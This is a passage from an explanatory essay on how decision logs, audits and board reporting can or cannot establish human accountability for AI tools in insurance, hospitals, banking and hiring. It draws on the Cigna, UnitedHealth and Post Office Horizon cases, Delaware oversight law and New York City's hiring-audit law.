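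SB 1120 also lets the state inspect the tool. To check whether the physician really made the decision, an inspector would need to see what the software recommended, which parts of the patient's file the physician opened, and what the physician wrote. The law requires no such record and sets no minimum time for the review. An insurer could therefore name a physician on every letter while giving that physician little chance to disagree with the software.

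Texas SB 815 is worded more strictly. It bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", but still allows AI for administrative support. If software sorts requests into "likely approve" and "likely refuse" before a doctor reads them, the insurer may call that support while the patient calls it part of the refusal. The dispute would depend on whether the doctor saw the label before reading the request. The insurance commissioner can audit a reviewer's use of such systems at any time, and an audit is more useful if the reviewer has logged the label and the order in which the doctor saw the label and the request.

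Neither state's law generally applies to health plans that large employers fund themselves, because a federal law on employee benefits overrides state insurance rules. The same software could refuse the same scan for two people in the same city, and only the one whose employer bought insurance would have the state's protection.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

President Trump tried to curb state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). An executive order can't itself cancel a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

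In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as covering state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Most of the laws in this section govern how lenders, employers, insurers and clinicians use a tool, so they would probably survive under that wording. Colorado's documentation duties for developers seem more likely to be overridden. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

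Neither draft has become law. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on the main AI questions before the November elections, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for the Colorado and California deadlines on 1 January. A company that designs its records around a federal override would be relying on a bill whose wording is still unsettled.

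If Congress overrode Colorado's law, a refused borrower would lose less than a rejected job applicant. The borrower would lose the model's version number and the right to a human review, but the bank would still have to give its specific reasons under Regulation B and would still need the stored points to get them right. Job applicants have no general federal right to reasons, so without the state law an employer could usually reject them without explanation.

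## What boards need from the records

State laws on notices and appeals protect the person a decision affects. Directors rarely see these decisions, but they have to make sure the company can find out when its decisions go wrong. Delaware's law on this duty is the most important in the United States because most large US companies are incorporated there. Many hospitals are nonprofits governed by other states' laws, so suppose the hospital in the head-CT case belongs to a commercial chain incorporated in Delaware.

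### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the leading case, *Caremark* (1996), they must show that the directors either set up no system for reporting problems to them or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

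In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a fatal listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no process for discussing food safety. The court required directors, at a minimum, to "try" to create a reasonable monitoring system at board level (Skadden, 2019). Blue Bell's nominal compliance with the FDA's rules on monitoring food safety did not show that the board monitored anything (JD Supra). By the same reasoning, the hospital chain's directors could not rely on the head-CT tool's FDA clearance to show that they had monitored the tool.

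These claims seldom succeed. The judge who decided *Caremark* called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show that the outcome can depend on how the board oversees safety. After two crashes killed 346 people, the directors failed to get a claim dismissed, and the case settled for $237.5 million and a set of reforms. Shareholders sued again after a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024. Zurn (2026) dismissed that claim in August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years.

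Shareholders who brought a board oversight claim against Boeing filled 95 pages with routine board reports that they called red flags. The judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, as Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. That should reassure directors who worry that asking for an AI tool's error rates will only create evidence against them.

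No claim about AI is known to have met the *Caremark* standard. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided such a claim, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* still found no final decision in June. A lawsuit in a California federal court accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings about AI, but it concerns training data rather than decisions about individuals, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

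Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but changes how directors prove good faith. Companies increasingly use AI to decide which problems to report upwards, so a board may see no warnings because the software has stopped finding problems. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, but they could face liability if they never asked why alerts fell while complaints and lawsuits rose.

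Delaware judges also give directors wide discretion over business risks but none to break the law. Deciding how many false alarms to tolerate from a head-CT tool is largely a business and clinical judgment. But California requires a clinician to make the decision to refuse coverage, so if an insurer's directors learned that its doctors there were signing AI refusals without reading them, they could not treat that as an acceptable risk.

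### From one entry to a quarterly figure

Suppose the chain runs 10,000 head scans through the tool each quarter. The tool flags 500 of them, and radiologists dismiss 100 of the flags. The directors need a summary, but even a simple one can mislead. A board report could give "the override rate" as 1%, the share of all scans, or as 20%, the share of flags.

Each figure therefore needs a stored definition and a list of the entries it counts. An internal auditor who doubts the 100 dismissals could then open those entries, find entry 4417 and check whether the radiologist had seen the flag. The auditor should not report to the radiology department, and the directors do not need to see patients' names.

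The board also needs to see serious cases individually, because one patient's permanent brain damage barely changes a quarterly percentage. Boeing's safety committee received reports on particular incidents and their causes as well as general figures. Shareholders may also read the reports. Delaware law lets them inspect certain company records before they sue, and Boeing's shareholders used that right to obtain board papers. A company will have difficulty defending a figure that it can't recompute from its entries.

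### Why few overrides can be a bad sign

Now suppose that radiologists dismiss only 10 of the 500 flags, or 2%, which a director might take as good news. The table shows two hospitals that would report that rate.

| Invented figures for 500 flags | Accurate tool, attentive radiologists | Weaker tool, inattentive radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong flags that radiologists dismiss | 10 | 10 |
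| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags among the 490 accepted | 0 | 90 |

The "weaker" tool here is about as accurate as the best one in the Stockholm study, where a fifth of the flags were wrong. An override rate of 2% for the "weaker" tool should alarm the board.

The board can find out which hospital this is by checking the accepted flags. A second radiologist could reread 20 of the flagged scans, mixed with unflagged ones so that the reader can't guess which the tool marked. At the hospital with inattentive radiologists, about four of the 20 would show no bleed, and the chance that all 20 showed one would be less than 2%.

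The chain could also test radiologists' attention directly. Boeing had a programme called Gold Coin, in which staff left debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it. A hospital could insert archived scans with deliberately wrong flags into a routine worklist. Attentive radiologists would dismiss nearly all of 20 such flags, while those in the right-hand column would dismiss about two. The test scans must not delay real emergencies or end up in a patient's chart, and radiologists who know a test is under way may read more carefully than usual.

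Existing records can also help. If radiologists enter a first opinion before they see the tool's flag, the auditor can count how often they changed a correct reading to match it. If a new software release raises twice as many false alarms and the override rate stays the same, the radiologists probably aren't checking its flags. Viewing times are weaker evidence, because a quick reading may be competent.

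### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor has 200 randomly chosen entries reread and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one entry is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 200 are correct is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 errors among the quarter's 10,000 scans.

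The upper limit on the true error rate is roughly three divided by the size of the clean sample. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 entries without an error. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only 80%, the limit for a clean sample of 200 is about 1.9%.

Random samples are poor at finding rare but serious errors. If the tool and the radiologist both missed five bleeds among the 9,500 unflagged scans, a sample of 200 of those scans would have only a 10% chance of including one. The chain would do better to reread all 100 scans with dismissed flags and to search its charts for patients who came back with a bleed.

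### Outcomes, groups, gaps and delays

The most informative measure is a comparison of outcomes after accepted and overridden recommendations, but hospitals often learn more about what happened after the accepted ones. A patient whose flag was accepted usually stays for further scans, which soon reveal a false alarm, but the hospital may not find out that a radiologist was wrong to dismiss a flag, because that patient goes home.

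Suppose 30 of the 100 patients with dismissed flags later had another scan, and three of them turned out to have had a bleed that the radiologist missed. Reporting that "3% of overrides were wrong" would mean assuming that the other 70 patients had no missed bleed. The follow-up scans show only that between 3 and 73 of the dismissals were wrong. Rereading the original scans would narrow that range. Banks have a harder problem, because an applicant they refuse never gets the chance to repay the loan.

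A difference between groups may be due to chance. Suppose radiologists dismissed 54 of 300 flags for men (18%) and 46 of 200 for women (23%). The 95% range for the true difference runs from about 2 percentage points lower for women to 12 points higher, so there may be no real difference. If the same rates persisted for a year, the range would narrow to between 1 and 9 points higher for women, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

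Even then, the board would not know whether the tool raised more false alarms for women or the radiologists wrongly dismissed more bleeds in women. The patients' outcomes could show which happened. Directors should also ask how many comparisons the analysts made. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 95% level.

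Reports to the board should give the number of missing entries next to every other figure. If the record holds 9,970 entries for 10,000 scans and there are five known errors, the 30 missing cases could bring the total to as many as 35. The unrecorded cases may also be the ones that went wrong. Boeing workers removed four bolts from the door plug, closed it without them and made no record of the removal. The board's committees had been receiving regular updates on record-keeping, including plans for better dashboards, but a dashboard could not have shown the unrecorded removal.

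Time to escalation measures how long a serious problem takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Boeing's reporting system was meant to inform the board or its safety committee within 24 hours of the company learning of a significant incident, or as soon as reasonably practicable. An average or median can hide the worst delay. If nine cases take one day and the tenth takes 60, the median is one day, so the board also needs the longest delay and the number of cases still open. The measure also needs a clear starting point. In the head-CT case, counting from the second scan would leave out the two days when nobody knew about the bleed.

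Delaware law doesn't require any of these measures. A board that received only the misleading 2% figure every quarter and discussed it in good faith would probably meet its legal duty.

### How financial regulators treat models

Bank supervisors have dealt with overrides for much longer than hospital boards. The 2011 US guidance on model risk, in the version published by the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, told banks to analyse the reasons for overrides and track their outcomes. It treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as often a sign that the model needed revision. That makes sense for a credit model, but a tool that flags possible bleeds can be useful even if radiologists dismiss a fifth of its flags. The guidance also did not warn that a very low override rate could mean nobody was checking.

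In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced this guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which doesn't mention overrides. It does recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and having independent experts with enough standing to force changes. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that uses agents to check loan applications has little specific guidance on them. The OCC, which supervises national banks, has said the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

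Canada's regulator of banks and insurers, OSFI, is going further. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI and machine learning. Senior management must ensure that the board receives appropriate reports on model risk. Institutions should set thresholds for poor performance and procedures for escalating it. The guideline lists "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model.

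The guideline lists the information required for each model, not for each decision. For the invented loan model LoanPoints 3.4, a Canadian bank would record the version, owner, approver, data sources, approved uses, limitations and date of the next review. Directors could see from this record who had approved the model and for what. The record would not contain the refused applicant's 572 points, which the bank needs for an accurate adverse-action notice. To count overrides, a bank would need some record of individual decisions, but it could keep a tally without the reasons or outcomes.

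Twelve US states have been testing a set of questions on insurers' use of AI since March 2026, according to the NAIC (2026), the national association of insurance regulators. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that companies should be able to produce monitoring records and proof that their controls work. Under a separate proposal, regulators could seek change logs and audit trails from outside vendors of pricing and underwriting models. A vendor that has to give these records to a regulator would find it harder to tell an insurer that it doesn't have them.

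### What liability insurers ask

Insurers that sell directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance also have a reason to look at these records, because they often pay when shareholders sue directors. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) contrasts Blue Bell, whose directors went to trial, with the many companies whose insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims.

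Public evidence on what insurers ask about AI is thin and comes mostly from commentators. State of AI, a self-published site, reports that AIG, AXA XL, Hiscox and others have added AI questions to their 2026 renewal forms for cyber insurance. According to the site, the five most common topics are which AI tools the company uses, its rules for using them, what data they expose, how people oversee their outputs, and how the company would respond to an incident. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026), on the same site, reports that insurers now want logs and proof that controls have been tested, and that D&O insurers also ask about reports to the board. Companies without good answers may face exclusions or lower limits on cover.

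A hospital chain could answer most of these questions with a policy document and a list of tools, but its decision records can contradict its answer about human oversight. If the chain states that a radiologist reviews every flagged image, but the display log shows that nobody opened a third of them, the insurer may dispute a later claim by arguing that the application was misleading. The chain should therefore check this answer against the records before signing the form.

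*Regulators' Scary Demand on Insurance AI*, a trade article from Insurance Thought Leadership, advises companies to name a reviewer for every high-stakes AI decision and to record when reviewers overrule the system. An insurer or regulator then has someone to question. But all 500 flags in the table's right-hand column could carry a radiologist's name, including the 90 false alarms that radiologists accepted.

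## Whether such records have made anyone answerable

An insurer that has a reviewer's name for every flag knows whom to question, but someone still has to question the reviewer and act on the answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines an actor as accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgment, and if it may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a company's board.

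Entry 4417 partly explains what happened with the head CT. It shows that the radiologist opened the marked image and mistook the bleed for a calcification. People with access to the log and the power to act on it still have to ask questions, reach a judgment and impose any consequences. Courts have ruled on few disputes over medical AI, so the best evidence of whether this happens comes from insurance claims, post office accounts and hiring.

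### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees said that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

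The reporters had seen Cigna's spreadsheets. Every month the company gave its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases each had cleared in its PxDx system. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. Cigna kept these figures to manage its staff. When asked for comment, Maryland's insurance regulator had to rely on a reporter's description of the system.

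The patients had only their refusal letters. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one for a $350 vitamin D test, signed by a Cigna doctor who called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden won without learning how Cigna had reached its decision, and his win didn't help other patients. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

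Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment and that nobody loses care, because the reviews take place after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether or not it is one, the timings are strong evidence that the doctors were not reading files. They can't show how many refusals were wrong, since some of the tests may have fallen outside the patients' cover.

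Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over PxDx. To challenge the system, a patient has to show that it refused their claim, but the letters didn't mention PxDx, so only Cigna's records could show whether it had. Cigna filed a sworn statement from one of its doctors on this point, and the judge ruled that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to sue over the system, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's direct claim for unpaid benefits. The 2025 ruling, also covered in Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, let the plaintiffs pursue other claims.

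Since then the patients' lawyers have obtained far more than the reporters did. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a scheduling request that both sides filed in August, states that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. By then the lawyers were questioning Cigna's staff under oath, jointly with lawyers in a similar case in Connecticut. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A court may therefore not decide whether a 1.2-second review was lawful until more than four and a half years after the first report.

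### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lawsuit over the tool is about whether UnitedHealth's doctors still decided when to stop paying for care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

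Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also explains the widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate". According to the complaint, about 90% of appeals succeeded, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The true share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is almost certainly too high for all refusals, but no one can calculate the right figure from appeals alone.

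A staff target may reveal more than a log of individual cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the news outlet STAT saw internal documents in which managers told clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. A log might show that the tool projected 17 days and that a doctor ended cover on day 17, but it could not show whether the doctor agreed with the projection or was afraid to miss the target.

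The company says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but the breach of contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's own policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide, which gave the court a standard for judging the use of AI.

UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge refused in September 2025, finding that this would cause delay and duplicate work. In March 2026, a second ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, set out what the company must produce and what it may withhold.

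| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether it was meant to supplant physicians | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board, with the members' names | Its internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Performance and pay records of the staff who recommend how long care should last | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
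| Projected savings on care after hospital | General figures for revenue and profit |
| Government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Everything else it has given to government bodies |

The order covers documents from January 2017 onward, starting two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The judge cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change. The company must also name the doctors and coordinators involved in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's.

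Most of what the judge ordered disclosed would never appear in a decision record, because it concerns what the company wanted from the tool and what it rewarded its staff for doing. Withholding the source code makes sense in a dispute about who made the decisions, but it would make it hard for the plaintiffs to show that the predictions were poor.

UnitedHealth then said it needed an extra month because records going back nearly nine years were difficult to collect (InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). On 1 September the judge let it amend its defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The patients want back the extra premium they say they paid for doctors to manage their care. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they objected that UnitedHealth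 had waited too long to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. If that defence succeeds, the patients might not recover the premium even if the records prove a broken promise.

### When courts believed the computer

In both insurance cases, patients are using a company's records against the company. The UK Post Office used incorrect computer records against the people who ran its branches.

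These subpostmasters did their accounts on Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from them and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting were reportedly based on Horizon evidence (Mayer Brown, 2025).

A change in the law made these cases easier to bring. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Courts then presumed that the computer had been working unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary, so the Post Office no longer had to prove that Horizon was reliable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always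 right". The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

A defendant could rebut the presumption in theory, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that this takes evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £26,000, had to represent himself in a civil trial in 2007. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000.

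Horizon had an audit log throughout. Fujitsu stored branch transactions in an archive and sealed the files with checksums, a form of hash. As with any tamper-evident storage, the seals could not correct figures that were already wrong when stored. The Post Office also brought many prosecutions without obtaining the archived data, even though the defendants blamed the software.

The most damaging records of faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, were those Fujitsu's engineers kept for their own use. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's reports on individual faults and its log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. Using these records, the High Court found that bugs could cause shortfalls, that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's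 accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, much of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

The presumption was still in force after the scandal. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on it and proposed that any reform should cover output generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely captures. It listed automated reports based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices among the likely inclusions, and photographs, emails and breathalyser readouts among the exclusions. The head-CT tool's score of 0.63 would clearly count as generated. The time at which the radiologist opened the image is harder to classify, because software writes that entry too, but only to record what somebody did.

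Some members of the House of Lords wanted to act sooner, and in February 2026 they proposed bringing back the pre-2000 rule. A milder version followed in the March debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The legal charity JUSTICE supported the campaign partly because of AI, according to its briefing page *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

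The sponsors withdrew the amendment after a minister showed willingness to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister's research described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. He also asked for changes to the civil rules, because changing only the criminal ones would not help someone in Castleton's position. The presumption remained in force after the debate. The government that opened the review left office in 2026, and the review's page still says that a summary of responses will follow "in due course".

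Ministers have also argued that the presumption was not the main cause. According to the technology news site DIGIT, they blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption could protect a court from a party that misleads it. That is a fair point, but the Post Office would have found it much harder to withhold the error log if it had been required to prove that Horizon worked.

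### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

The Horizon records came out through litigation after nearly twenty years, whereas New York City tried to make employers publish audit results from the start. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

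The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and they don't have to publish or explain their decision. An employer that regards its software's ranking as one factor among several can decide the law doesn't apply.

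For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required material and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have used no such tool, decided that the law did not cover theirs, or broken the law, and outsiders could not tell which. The researchers therefore called the result "null compliance" and did not report a rate of violations.

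New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline as members of the public, about three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers behave.

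Even with full compliance, an employer could publish an audit showing very unequal results and go on using the tool, because the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. The audit also covers applicants as groups, so a rejected applicant could not learn from it how the software had assessed their own application.

### The sceptics

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, and that organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to check. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". They add that outsiders tend to distrust companies' internal audits of AI,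 partly because companies seldom release the results.

The same could easily happen in a hospital. If management counts how many overrides have a reason attached, radiologists will learn to type a stock reason such as "calcification", and the figure will reach 100% while the quality of the readings stays the same.

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who can see how a system works may still have no power to change it, and that disclosure can leave individuals to do work that a regulator ought to do. They add that an organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much. Law firms with search software can use the 2.1 million pages from Cigna, but van Terheyden could not have used them.

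*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because after an accident the operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where the operators had limited information about what the automation was doing. The subpostmasters fit this pattern of blame well, and some of the mock jurors who moved an AI's share of fault to its user behaved as Elish would predict.

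The entry for the head CT has the same weakness. It identifies one person, R-118, and records the timing of that person's actions to the second. It doesn't identify who set the threshold at 0.50, who bought the tool or who decided how many scans one radiologist should read in a night. Logging the radiologist's behaviour in more detail would worsen this imbalance.

### The replies

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, accept that disclosure is often useless and propose proof instead. Before making any decisions, an organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which keeps the rule secret but makes any later change detectable. For each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data, without revealing the rule or anyone else's data. One of their examples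 is the US visa lottery, where the method would let applicants confirm that officials had not rigged the draw.

This method would settle some of the disputes over AI records. The vendor of the head-CT tool could prove that release 4.2.1 produced the 0.63 score without handing over the model. But it shows only that an organisation followed its own procedure. Cigna could have proved that it applied the same list to all 300,000 claims, and its patients would still have said that a doctor should have read their files.

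Records have also exposed wrongdoing. Reporters had figures on Cigna's batch refusals, and not just former employees' descriptions, because they had scorecards and other internal documents. Without the error log, the subpostmasters would have had much more trouble proving that the bugs existed. These records also moved the blame upwards, away from the nearest human, because they documented what the organisation knew and wanted. That answers part of Elish's objection, but it also shows that a log of front-line decisions isn't enough.

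Verma and colleagues also cite ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters used Florida's public-records law to get the scores of more than 7,000 people and compared them with later arrests. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups, and researchers could test both arguments on the same data. This added to what was known about the tool, but two months after the study, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it, with written warnings.

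### Records that cannot answer the question

Sometimes a court has the record but still can't use it to answer the question before it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, the July 2026 paper on whether logs can support findings about human oversight, tries to define exactly when this happens. Its test applies to yes-or-no questions about specific events. To answer such a question, a court needs a record that labels the events by the relevant legal category and contains the relation between them on which the answer depends.

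In the paper's example, one AI agent at a bank reads confidential documents about a deal, and another sends a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted. Even a complete and well-protected log of both actions can't establish whether the message drew on the documents, so it can't show whether the barrier between the two departments held.

Oversight depends on whether a human was able to intervene, so the record has to show that somebody had the authority and enough time to do so when the decision was made. A log with the output, the signature and the time of each could meet a duty to record events without showing either. Entry 4417 is better on time, because it shows that the warning was on the worklist for seven minutes before the radiologist signed, but it contains nothing about authority. That authority can't safely be inferred from the radiologist's job, because people might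 also have assumed that UnitedHealth's clinical staff were free to dismiss a recommendation before they heard about the 1% target.

Showing that oversight didn't happen takes much less evidence than showing that it did. The Cigna scorecards don't record whether a reviewer had the authority to approve a claim, but they still rule oversight out, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A sparse log is therefore likely to help a hospital's opponents more than the hospital.

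Passing the paper's test is necessary but not sufficient, since somebody could label events falsely or leave some out, and a field marked "authorised to override: yes" might hide a target like UnitedHealth's. The test does not cover fairness across many decisions. So far, the argument rests on constructed examples. The author plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts, the first with a plain log, the second with a log that also shows how events relate, and the third with the legal labels added. If the first panel does as well as the third, the test is wrong or trivial.

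### What separated the cases

| Case | Records that mattered | How outsiders got them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Doctors' monthly counts and times | Reporters saw internal files | Lawsuits, with a trial set for November 2027 |
| UnitedHealth | Goals, staff targets, oversight files | Press reports, then a court order | Contract claims undecided |
| Post Office | Engineers' error log and fault reports | Disclosure to 555 claimants | Settlement and quashed convictions |
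| New York City | Published bias audits | Employers chose whether to publish | At least 17 potential violations that the city had missed |

Access to the records came through leaks and court orders, and the companies that held them hardly ever released them voluntarily. In New York, the organisation under scrutiny also decides whether there will be anything to examine.

Most of the useful records were ones the companies had made for their own purposes. Cigna wanted to measure productivity and Fujitsu wanted to fix bugs, so neither had much reason to make its records look good to a court. A record that a company creates to demonstrate compliance is likely to be tidier and less candid. Investigators who receive a decision record should also ask for the vendor's bug reports and the department's performance targets.

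Combining many people's cases also mattered. Castleton fought alone and lost, while a group of 555 people with lawyers and outside funding obtained the error log. The refusal Van Terheyden received looked like one doctor's mistake until reporters saw the totals. A patient harmed by a missed bleed can win a malpractice case on a single entry, because the question is whether one radiologist was careless. To show that the hospital had done nothing about a tool that kept raising false alarms, the patient would need the records of other people's scans.

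Access to records also achieves little without a standard for judging the conduct. California's rules require insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim, and UnitedHealth had promised its customers that physicians would decide. New York's law required audits but set no such standard for them. The burden of proof can matter just as much. The English presumption placed that burden on defendants who couldn't inspect Horizon, whereas the EU's new product liability rules presume a defect if a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

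By these measures our patient is better placed than a rejected job applicant. A malpractice court has to decide the case in front of it, applies a well-established standard of care, and can order damages. These advantages depend on the patient finding out that there was a flag.
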